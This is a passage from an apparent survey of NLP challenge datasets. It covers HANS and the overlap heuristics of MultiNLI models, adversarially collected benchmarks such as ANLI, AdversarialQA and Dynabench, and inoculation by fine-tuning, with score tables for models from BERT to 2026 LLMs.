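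The training set has 392,702 pairs, so a model that got all 261 exceptions wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy. Of these exceptions, 133 may do little to discourage the overlap heuristic, because they have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn that a missing negation means contradiction and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 exceptions, or about one in every 3,000 training pairs. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

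McCoy and colleagues conjectured that MultiNLI has few exceptions to the heuristic because crowd workers wrote its hypotheses. They doubted that any one kind of text was the cause, since MultiNLI covers several genres. If the conjecture is right, other datasets made this way would also have few exceptions.

### How HANS was built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates whose correct label is entailment and five whose correct label is not. One of the subsequence templates is

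The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V

where N₁ and N₂ are nouns, P is a preposition and V is a verb. Filling it in gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 10,000 for each heuristic and 30,000 in all. To keep the heuristics apart, they made sure that no lexical overlap pair also met the subsequence condition, and that no subsequence pair also met the constituent condition.

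The templates use a vocabulary of people and actions in which any noun can sensibly be the subject of any verb, or the object of any verb that takes one. Otherwise, a model given a premise about a student reading a book could reject the hypothesis "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without comparing the two sentences.

The second control concerns verbs that can take either a noun or a whole clause. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model could hardly be expected to get this right if its training data only had "believed" before a noun. Every verb in HANS therefore occurs at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction that the test requires.

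Templates allow this control but limit variety. Pairs from the same template differ almost only in vocabulary, so HANS is closer to 30 questions, each worded 1,000 ways, than to 30,000 separate questions.

### Why the two labels need separate scores

HANS merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment, because McCoy and colleagues often found it hard to choose between them. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since the actor may have helped the judge too. But a reader would normally infer that the actor did not, so the hypothesis could also be a contradiction in the loose sense that NLI annotators use. A model trained on MultiNLI still chooses among three labels, and both neutral and contradiction count as non-entailment.

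Half the pairs have each label. If E is the percentage of entailed pairs that a model gets right and N is the percentage of non-entailed pairs, then

overall accuracy = (E + N) / 2

A model that always answers "entailment" gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong, so it scores 50% overall. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% overall, with 50% on each label. The overall score measures how well a model separates the two labels, but separate scores for each label are needed to show which answer it favours. An overall score of 75% could mean 75% on both labels, or 100% on entailed pairs and 50% on the rest.

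### What models and people scored

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: DAM, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; SPINN, which builds its representation of a sentence along a parse tree; and BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard sizes of BERT. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on MultiNLI and each part of HANS.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
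|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models were not guessing, although their overall scores of 50% to 55% were close to chance. A model that guessed would get about half the non-entailed pairs right, but these models got nearly all of them wrong, as expected if they relied on the heuristics.

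BERT's few successes were concentrated in certain templates. It accepted every invalid inference that swapped subject and object. It did better with conjunctions, rejecting 39% of invalid inferences such as the one from "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" to "The actor saw the doctor". But it also rejected 23% of the valid inferences from conjunctions, its worst result on any entailed template, so part of that 39% comes from a general tendency to reject inferences from such sentences.

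Its 49% on clauses introduced by "if" and similar words is more impressive, because it made no mistakes on the matching valid inferences from clauses introduced by words such as "because". But it scored 0% on the main clauses of the same "if" sentences, always accepting inferences such as "The lawyer danced" from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

HANS is also hard for people. Crowd workers averaged 76%, while workers from the same marketplace had scored 92% on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97%. Some of the workers' errors may be due to haste. McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 workers for missing at least one of ten very easy control questions, and those who remained spent about nine seconds on each pair. Some of the sentences are also known to mislead readers. In an older psychology experiment, people read "As Jerry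 played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then said Jerry had played the violin.

However, the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pairs, getting 75% of the entailed pairs right and 77% of the others. If they had relied on the heuristics, they would have done well on the entailed pairs and badly on the rest, as the models did.

### Training data or architecture

McCoy and colleagues blame MultiNLI more than the design of the models. They cite Yoav Goldberg's finding that BERT is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset is unlikely to have erased that ability, so BERT probably had the information needed to reject a swapped sentence but hadn't learned to use it for inference. BERT and ESIM also solved HANS almost perfectly once similar examples were added to their training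 data, so neither design prevents a model from learning the distinctions.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" treats SPINN's higher scores on non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs as evidence that architecture has some influence, but this evidence is thin. On subsequence pairs, SPINN scored 4 points higher than DAM and ESIM when the correct label was non-entailment and 4 points lower when it was entailment, so all three models scored 51% overall. On constituent pairs, SPINN scored 2 points higher overall.

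Later the same year, *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) provided better evidence that the model matters. Chien and Kalita fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large, which has twice as many layers, on MultiNLI. The two differed by less than 2 points on MultiNLI itself. On HANS's non-entailed pairs, BERT-large scored 83% for lexical overlap, 31% for subsequence and 45% for constituent, compared with 55%, 9% and 23% for BERT-base. The 23% is based on BERT-base's scores on the individual templates. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of the non-entailed templates, with the earlier BERT-base for comparison.

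| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT-base, McCoy | BERT-base, Chien | BERT-large, Chien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 73 | 99 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 | 72 | 97 |
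| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6 | 29 | 67 |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 49 | 77 | 99 |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1 | 0 | 0 |

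The training set was the same throughout, so it can't be the whole explanation for BERT-base's failures. But the two versions of BERT-base, which also share an architecture, differ by 73 points on swapped subjects and objects. Scores on HANS vary widely between training runs, which makes any single figure in the table unreliable but fits McCoy and colleagues' main point. MultiNLI evidently contains too little evidence to determine whether a model learns to track who did what to whom, so the result depends on the model's size, its pretraining and chance.

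All three models fail on some templates. In sentences with "unless", for example, BERT-large nearly always rejects the clause that follows "unless" and never rejects the main clause, although neither is entailed. The model seems to have learned to reject the words next to "unless" without learning how the condition affects the rest of the sentence.

### Later results, by fine-tuning and by prompting

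BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI is still far more accurate on entailed pairs than on the others. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the original experiment with BERT-base, which scored 52% overall and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of pairs. That works out to an accuracy of about 97% on entailed pairs and 7% on the others. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts, reports almost the same overall score for ordinary fine-tuning, 52.4%.

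Prompted models aren't fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of MultiNLI pairs, so they have less opportunity to learn the dataset's patterns. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten language models on 600 HANS pairs, with eight solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 9,000 pairs, with either zero or three solved examples. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the three heuristics and includes fine-tuned BERT models for comparison.

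| Model | Method | Entailed | Not entailed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (McCoy) | fine-tuned | 97.3 | 12.0 | 54.7 |
| BERT-large | fine-tuned | 95.6 | 53.2 | 74.4 |
| BERT-base (Min) | fine-tuned | 97 | 7 | 52 |
| Llama 2 70B | no examples | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | three examples | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 |
| PaLM | eight examples | 98 | 60 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | eight examples | 97 | 64 | 80.5 |
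| GPT-4 | three examples | 94.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | no examples | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |

In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was nearly as accurate on non-entailed pairs as on entailed ones. With no examples in the prompt, it got every non-entailed lexical overlap pair right, including those with the subject and object swapped. The remaining gap came from non-entailed constituent pairs, where it scored 80.0%, and subsequence pairs, where it scored 73.5%. Its much lower score in Mueller and colleagues' tests shows how much the result depends on the prompt, the model version and the sample of pairs.

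The prompt alone could push weaker models to extreme results. Adding three solved examples cut Llama 2 70B's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 43% to 3%, and a smaller model, ChatGLM3-6B, answered "entailment" every time. The examples probably made these models favour one label whatever the sentences said, since three are hardly enough to teach a rule about syntax. Not every model leaned towards entailment. Without examples, Mistral 7B got 82% of the non-entailed pairs right and only 54% of the entailed ones.

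Mueller and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs for eight of the ten they tested, including GPT-4, which fell from 64% to 58%. They concluded that this can make models rely more on the heuristics, whereas Yuan and colleagues concluded that it notably reduces reliance on shortcuts.

Their figures for Llama 2 13B show why accuracy on the two labels has to be read together. Step-by-step prompting raised the model's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 16% to 58% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98% to 55%, so overall accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.5%. The model was no longer biased towards "entailment", but it was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

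More recent papers tend to report only overall accuracy. Min and colleagues got 82% from GPT-4o without examples. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, used eight examples from SNLI and got 88.1% from GPT-4o, 86.9% from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73.1% from Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model scores 88% on equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, it must get at least 76% of the non-entailed pairs right, even if it gets every entailed pair right. That is far above BERT's results, but accuracy on the two labels could still differ by up to 24 points.

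Honda and Oka also gave models solved examples with an argument for each possible label, and asked the models to consider all the labels before choosing. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose to 85.4%, while GPT-4o's rose by less than a point. A higher score doesn't always mean better inference. Min and colleagues added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, which raised GPT-4o's score to 87% on HANS but lowered it from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording and made the model answer "no" more often, which raises scores on HANS.

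The gap between the labels has therefore narrowed a great deal for the best prompted models but has not clearly closed, and it remains wide for BERT models fine-tuned in the usual way. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4o and would probably have little trouble with the HANS sentences. However, a near-perfect score would be hard to interpret, because HANS and its generating code have been public since 2019 and may have been in the models' training data.

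### Other tests of this kind

Templates suit any inference whose correct answer follows from the form of the sentence. McCoy and colleagues borrowed a template-built set from Dasgupta and colleagues (2018) that contains comparisons, such as one animal being nastier than another. Swapping the two animals changes the meaning but keeps all the words. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got all the entailed pairs right but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones. HANS contains neither this vocabulary nor this construction, so BERT's bias towards entailment wasn't limited to HANS's templates.

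Other template sets test monotonicity, which concerns whether a statement stays true when one of its terms becomes broader or narrower. "Every actor danced" entails "Every tall actor danced", but "Some actor danced" doesn't entail "Some tall actor danced". Others test presupposition. "The judge stopped shouting" and "The judge didn't stop shouting" both imply that the judge had been shouting, so a model that treats "didn't" as a sign of contradiction will get the second inference wrong.

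Dedicated tests of quantifiers such as "all", "some" and "no" have existed since at least 2018, and the strongest models now handle simple cases well. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models on 160 syllogisms, short arguments with two quantified premises. Six models correctly judged the validity of more than 95% of them. The weakest models tended to go by whether the conclusion was believable, which is also a shortcut but doesn't depend on shared words.

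Deeply nested sentences are still difficult. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) asked questions about sentences with clauses inside clauses, like its title. It compared plausible sentences with implausible ones, where a guess based on what usually happens will fail. On the hard questions at the sixth level of complexity, Claude scored 18.0% for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. With reasoning mode on, it scored 58.8% and 60.8%.

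## Examples written by people to make a model fail

McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they already suspected that models relied on word overlap. To find weaknesses that no researcher has thought of, a tester can pay people to write sentences that a model gets wrong, letting them try each one on the model as they go. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in three rounds in *Adversarial NLI*, using the new examples from each round to train a stronger model for the next. Their dataset, ANLI, has 169,265 examples.

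### One round of Adversarial NLI

A writer hired through Mechanical Turk sees a premise and a target label, and must write a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will label wrongly. In the first two rounds, the premise is a Wikipedia passage of several sentences, much longer than SNLI's captions.

In one example, the premise was that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The interface showed the writer the model's probability for each label. The model predicted entailment, so the attempt succeeded, and the writer added a short explanation of the right answer. If the model had predicted contradiction, the writer would have tried again with the same premise and label, up to a limit of five tries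 in round 1 and ten in later rounds.

A hypothesis that seems to fool the model may just have the wrong label, so other workers check it. Two verifiers label the pair, and if both agree with the writer, the example counts as a verified error. For the melee sentence, one verifier chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction. When two verifiers agree on a different label, their label replaces the writer's. If the verifiers can't agree at all, the example is thrown out. Writers earn a bonus for each verified error.

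The development and test sets contain only verified errors. The training set contains all the other examples that were kept, including the hypotheses that the model labelled as the writer intended, which nobody checked. About 9.5% of all the examples, or some 16,000, are verified errors. Since 6,400 of those went into the development and test sets, verified errors make up only about 6% of the training set.

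### The three rounds

RoBERTa replaced BERT after round 1. Its training data also included FEVER, a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-large |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | the same, FEVER, round 1 | the same, round 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides |
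| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test examples | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
| Apparent errors (% of hypotheses) | 29.68 | 16.59 | 17.47 |
| Verified errors (% of hypotheses) | 18.33 | 8.07 | 8.60 |
| Median tries | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The verified error rate fell by more than half after round 1. It rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text; on that round's Wikipedia premises, it fell again, to 6.92%.

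The higher limit on tries may have exaggerated the first drop, because a premise on which every attempt fails adds ten correct answers to the model's record under the later rule, compared with five under the earlier one. But the limit can't explain why the median number of tries doubled from two to four, since four is within the old limit, so the later models do seem to have been harder to fool.

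Verification also mattered more as the models improved. Verifiers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1, but just under half in each later round. When a model makes fewer mistakes, the writers' own mistakes probably make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

Nie and colleagues kept some writers' examples out of the training data, so that a model couldn't do well on those writers' test examples by learning their habits. A RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 49.7% on examples by these writers and 53.7% on the whole test set. BERT scored 44.2% and 49.3%. The differences are small, and Nie and colleagues call them negligible, but a RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI did no worse on the test-only writers (31.4%) than on the whole set (31.1%). The gap appears only after training on ANLI, which suggests that the models learned some habits of the writers they were trained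 on.

### Why the model in the loop scores near zero

The BERT model that the round 1 writers faced scores 0.0% on the round 1 test set because the set contains only examples the model got wrong. The score doesn't measure how often BERT fails, even on hypotheses written to fool it, since the model gave the intended label for about 70% of those.

In rounds 2 and 3, the writers faced several copies of RoBERTa trained from different random starting points, and the system picked one at random for each turn. Every test example had fooled the copy picked, but another copy might get it right, so the score could be above zero. The score was 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. Both are well below the 33.3% expected from guessing, which means the writers had mostly found weaknesses that the copies shared.

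Some of the weaknesses were specific to one design, however. A RoBERTa trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI, as the round 1 BERT had been, scored 47.6% on the examples that had all defeated BERT. That is a poor score for a model with 90.8% on MultiNLI, but it is a long way from zero. (Whether such a test is fair to the model that helped to select it is a separate matter.)

### The inferences that fooled the models

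An expert labeled 500 development examples from each round with the kinds of inference they require. The table gives the percentage of examples that require each kind. An example can require several kinds, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of inference | Example or explanation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge and reasoning | A lamp post that a biker hit was stationary | 53 | 59 | 63 |
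| Numbers and quantities | Working out an age from a date | 38 | 32 | 10 |
| Tricky | Wordplay, changed word order, or what a speaker implies | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| Standard | Negation, "and", comparison, cause and effect | 18 | 21 | 27 |
| Word meaning | "Laid waste to" used for an assassination | 13 | 21 | 27 |
| Names and references | Working out whom a pronoun or name refers to | 13 | 20 | 18 |

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, extended this count to all 3,200 development examples, which took one linguist several hundred hours. Outside knowledge and reasoning were again the most common category in every round, at 58% to 64% of examples. Examples involving numbers made up 40.8% of round 1, 38.5% of round 2 and 20.3% of round 3. The round 3 figure is twice that of the earlier count, but in both counts numerical examples become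 much rarer in round 3.

The change in source texts explains the drop in numerical examples better than any improvement in how the models handled numbers, even though the round 3 model had trained on over 62,000 examples from the earlier rounds. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of all the Wikipedia examples in the development sets involve numbers, compared with 17.2% of the news examples and 3.5% of the fiction. Rounds 1 and 2 account for about 793 of the 873 numerical Wikipedia examples, so the other 80 must come from the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3. At 40% of those examples, numbers played as large a part in successful attacks on Wikipedia text in round 3 as they had in round 1.

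### What the hypothesis gives away

ANLI's hypotheses were supposed to be free of the cues that let a model label SNLI examples without the premise. To check, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without premises. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns of scores are for models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI together, and the last is for a hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI.

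| Tested on | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only | Hypothesis only, no ANLI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| MultiNLI matched | 91.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| ANLI round 1 | 73.8 | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| ANLI round 2 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 |
| ANLI round 3 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 32.2 |

In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, RoBERTa scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher when it saw the premise. Either the examples were too hard for it or the training data were poor. Nie and colleagues tested whether the data were poor by training RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about as well as BERT does after training on the much larger SNLI and MultiNLI, so a model can evidently learn to do inference from ANLI. The researchers concluded that the test sets were very difficult.

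They also describe the hypothesis-only scores as poor, which is true compared with SNLI, but 46.3% is 13 points better than guessing. The last column suggests that those 13 points come from the ANLI writers' own habits, which a model could learn from the ANLI training set. Cues learned from SNLI and MultiNLI don't help on ANLI, because every model in the loop had trained on those two datasets and would rarely have been fooled by an example that the old cues gave away. Even the simple word-counting classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on ANLI's hypotheses got between 42.0% and 43.1% on each round.

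Current language models depend much more on the premise than the hypothesis-only RoBERTa did. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the premise, six models kept between 15% and 37% of their above-chance performance on ANLI. By the same measure, the hypothesis-only RoBERTa had 83% of the full model's performance on round 2 and 86% on round 3. The comparison is loose because only RoBERTa was trained to work without premises.

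### The same method for question answering

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts et al., 2020) applied the method to extractive question answering. A worker reads a Wikipedia passage, writes a question and highlights the answer, and the model then answers the question. If the F1 between the two answers is above 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again. The threshold allows for harmless differences. If the worker highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the F1 is 80%, so the model wins.

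Bartolo and colleagues ran the procedure separately with BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD. They collected 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions against each model, and the combined 36,000 are known as AdversarialQA. Even the training portion contains only questions that the model got wrong, unlike ANLI's. The researchers did not retrain the models between the three collections, so any differences between the collections reflect the models' strength.

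Bartolo and colleagues had three other people try to answer each development and test question, because a wrong answer from the model could mean the question was bad. They discarded any question for which none of the three matched the question writer's answer. This removed 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa, some of which may have been valid but hard.

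The table shows how often writers beat each model and the F1 scores on the resulting test questions. "Retrained copies" differ from the model in the loop only in their random initialization and the order of the training examples.

| Model in the loop | Its F1 on SQuAD | Writers' success (%) | Same model | Retrained copies | RoBERTa trained on SQuAD | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4 | 5.5 | 21.3 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
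| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1 | 5.3 | 29.4 | 43.5 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0 | 5.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 73.7 |

The models in the loop score zero on exact match by construction. Their F1 is above zero only because a partly correct answer counts as a failure if it falls below the threshold. The retrained copies got between 12% and 19% of the questions exactly right, so some of the original failures were accidents of a single training run. But the copies still score far below their results on SQuAD, so most of the weaknesses come from the models' design or training data.

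Questions written against a weak model soon become easier for stronger models. RoBERTa, trained only on SQuAD, scored 64.3 F1 on the questions that BiDAF had answered wrongly, 14 points below people. Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people, but human F1 fell only about 5 points from the questions written against BiDAF to those written against RoBERTa, while RoBERTa's fell nearly 38.

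Matching words was also less useful for answering these questions. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged three words in SQuAD and two in the questions written against RoBERTa. Part of that difference may be due to advice in the interface, which told workers to avoid the passage's words if they wanted a chance of beating the model. More of the questions also required combining several facts or making a comparison.

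### Dynabench

Dynabench, an open-source web platform, was meant to keep collecting examples, whereas each of these projects had stopped. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe it as a replacement for fixed benchmarks, on which models now overtake people within a few years. Visitors or paid workers write examples against a current model and immediately see its answer, with an estimate of how much each word contributed to it. Other people then check the examples that fooled the model. The platform mainly measures a model by how often people can fool it.

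Dynabench started with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. ANLI supplied the first three rounds for NLI, and a fourth was under way when Kiela and colleagues wrote their paper. The fourth round used two models of different designs so that the examples wouldn't be tailored to one of them. AdversarialQA supplied the first round for question answering, and a second had begun against a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the first round's questions.

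Kiela and colleagues expected crowd workers to find it increasingly hard to make models fail, and predicted that linguists who specialise in finding models' weak points would become essential. In the later rounds of ANLI, fewer than one in ten attempts had produced a verified error.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found the approach appealing but pointed out that most of Dynabench's tasks had no human score to compare models with. They also worried that people paid to fool a model will look for rare cases and may keep returning to a weakness once they find one. A large collection of such examples can then give a distorted picture of the task.

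### Scores on ANLI since 2019

ANLI stayed difficult for the first large language models. GPT-3 scored barely above chance in 2020, even with solved examples in the prompt. Four years later, *Lost in Inference* reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the six models tested, did not pass 70% on the round 3 development set. Of the five NLI datasets in that comparison, ANLI had the most room for improvement.

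Two evaluations from November 2026 give more recent figures. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models on all three rounds, and Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested smaller open models on round 3. The table shows the best score for each of the smaller models, with the 2019 RoBERTa for comparison. Scores for the smaller models are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, and all other scores are accuracy. The OLMo scores are corrected for a constant preference for one answer.

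| Model | Solved examples in prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained on ANLI) | none | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5 | 66.2 | 50.9 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | none | 74.0 | 61.1 | 56.8 | 64.0 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 5 | 75.0 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | none | not given | not given | not given | 57.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | none | not given | not given | not given | 63.6 |
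| GPT-4o | none | not given | not given | not given | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none | not given | not given | not given | 75.2 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | none | not given | not given | not given | 77.9 |
| Phi-4 | 6 | not tested | not tested | 63.9 | |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28 or fewer | not tested | not tested | 64.1 | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | not tested | not tested | 66.8 | |

The later rounds are still harder, even for models that weren't used to select the examples. OLMo 3 32B, for instance, scores 14 points lower on round 3 than on round 1, so the difficulty isn't due only to RoBERTa's particular weaknesses.

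None of these models has saturated the benchmark, but the leading models of late 2026 are stronger than those in the table and would probably score higher. All the models in Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests except Grok also answered without reasoning first, which probably lowered their scores.

Results on AdversarialQA are similar for small and mid-sized models. The six that Perez and colleagues tested scored between 38 and 56 F1 without examples in the prompt. The best, Gemma 3 27B, reached 68.5 with 48 short examples, compared with 74 to 79 for people in the original study. Some of that improvement may come from learning the expected form of an answer, because F1 penalises correct answers that are too long.

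### Whether label errors set a ceiling

A flawless reader would still score below 100% on ANLI. The linguist who annotated the development sets rejected the gold label for 3.3% of the examples in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, and judged about another 3% ambiguous. A reader who missed only these examples would score about 94%, 16 points above Grok.

The real ceiling may be lower, because the linguist's job was to record what justified each gold label, and someone who already knows the label may be more inclined to accept it. In one example, the premise is that Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The gold label is contradiction, because "some" normally implies "not all". But in logic "all" entails "some", so there is a good case for answering "entailment". The linguist did not count this label as an error.

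Some labels also go out of date. One hypothesis describes *Toolbox Murders* as both 41 and 15 years old, which was correct in 2019 for the 1978 film and its 2004 remake. The gold label is entailment, but a model that uses today's date should not predict entailment.

Nie and colleagues didn't test people separately, but their verifiers provide a rough human comparison. Individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1 and 83.9% in round 3, close to the 85.8% for SNLI. A model that scores 78% is only about 6 to 8 points below these rates.

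Overall scores don't show how many of the remaining errors are real. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in every one. A similar check of a strong model's errors on ANLI would show whether much of the benchmark's remaining difficulty comes from disputed labels.

### The moving target

Nie and colleagues designed ANLI so that researchers could collect another round whenever models caught up, perhaps indefinitely. ANLI has lasted much longer than GLUE, a collection of language tasks that models saturated within a year, but mostly as the kind of fixed test it was meant to replace. The evaluations from 2024 and 2026 all used the original rounds, whose examples were chosen because they fooled BERT or RoBERTa in 2019.

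*Lost in Inference* reports that GPT-3's was the only major language model release up to late 2024 to include a score on any NLI benchmark. Keeping a benchmark difficult requires people to continue writing and checking new examples, which takes longer as models improve. In ANLI, the median time spent on each verified error had already risen from about two minutes in round 1 to three in round 2, and the models used in those rounds are now seven years old.

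## What failure on a challenge dataset shows

A low score on a challenge dataset can come from the training data, the model or the test. The training data may have held too few examples of the phenomenon for any model to learn it. The model may be unable to learn it from any reasonable number of examples. Or the test may be flawed, with wrong labels or a pattern that has little to do with the skill it is meant to measure. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the score alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

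### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to separate weaknesses of the data from weaknesses of the model. They fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples and test whether its performance recovers.

1. Train the model on the original benchmark, then score it on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
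2. Continue training on a few challenge examples, at most 1,000. Stop when the model's score on the original development set hasn't improved for five passes through the new data.
3. Score the model on both test sets again.

The share of the gap that closes is

(challenge score after − challenge score before) / (original score before − challenge score before)

If a model initially scores 75% on the original test and 45% on the challenge set, then reaches 72% on the challenge set, it has closed 27 points of the 30-point gap, or 90%.

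Liu and colleagues fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples, then test it again on both datasets. If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the model could learn the phenomenon, but the original training set had not taught it. If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to a weakness in the model. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels have different proportions or because one has an artifact that the other lacks.

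They tried this on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests with ESIM and DAM, and on Adversarial SQuAD with BiDAF and QANet, a similar reading-comprehension model.

| Challenge set | Challenge examples used | Gap | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 100 (ESIM) | over 90% closed | held |
| Negation | 100 (ESIM) | over 90% closed | held |
| Spelling | up to 1,000 | hardly changed | held |
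| Length | up to 1,000 | hardly changed | held |
| Numbers | 100 (ESIM), 750 (DAM) | all closed | fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 400 (BiDAF) | over 60% closed | fell by about 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set, so the overlap and negation tests probably exposed something MultiNLI lacks that a model can learn easily. What is missing may be minor, though, because every example in the overlap test ends in "and true is true", and a model can recover by learning to ignore that phrase. This would fit Naik and colleagues' BiLSTM, which learned one tautology and still failed on another.

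The spelling gap didn't close even for a version of ESIM that also read each word letter by letter, so the trouble wasn't only that misspelled words were unknown to the model. (The length gap was small to begin with. ESIM's score on that test was only 2.5% below its original one.)

The pretrained encoders that Aspillaga and colleagues tested offer a rough check on the inoculation results, because they too were fine-tuned on MultiNLI. RoBERTa lost 2.5 points on the length test and 4.7 on the spelling test, but 26 on word overlap and 31 on negation. A better model helped much more with the failures that inoculation had linked to the model than with those it had linked to the data. The check is only rough because pretraining also changes the data a model learns from, and web text contains plenty of spelling mistakes.

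### What the numerical test measured

The result on numbers looks odd, since nobody would expect a model to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't need to. Three rules label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs correctly, or 82%, without looking at a single number:

- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
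- If the phrase is in the hypothesis, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
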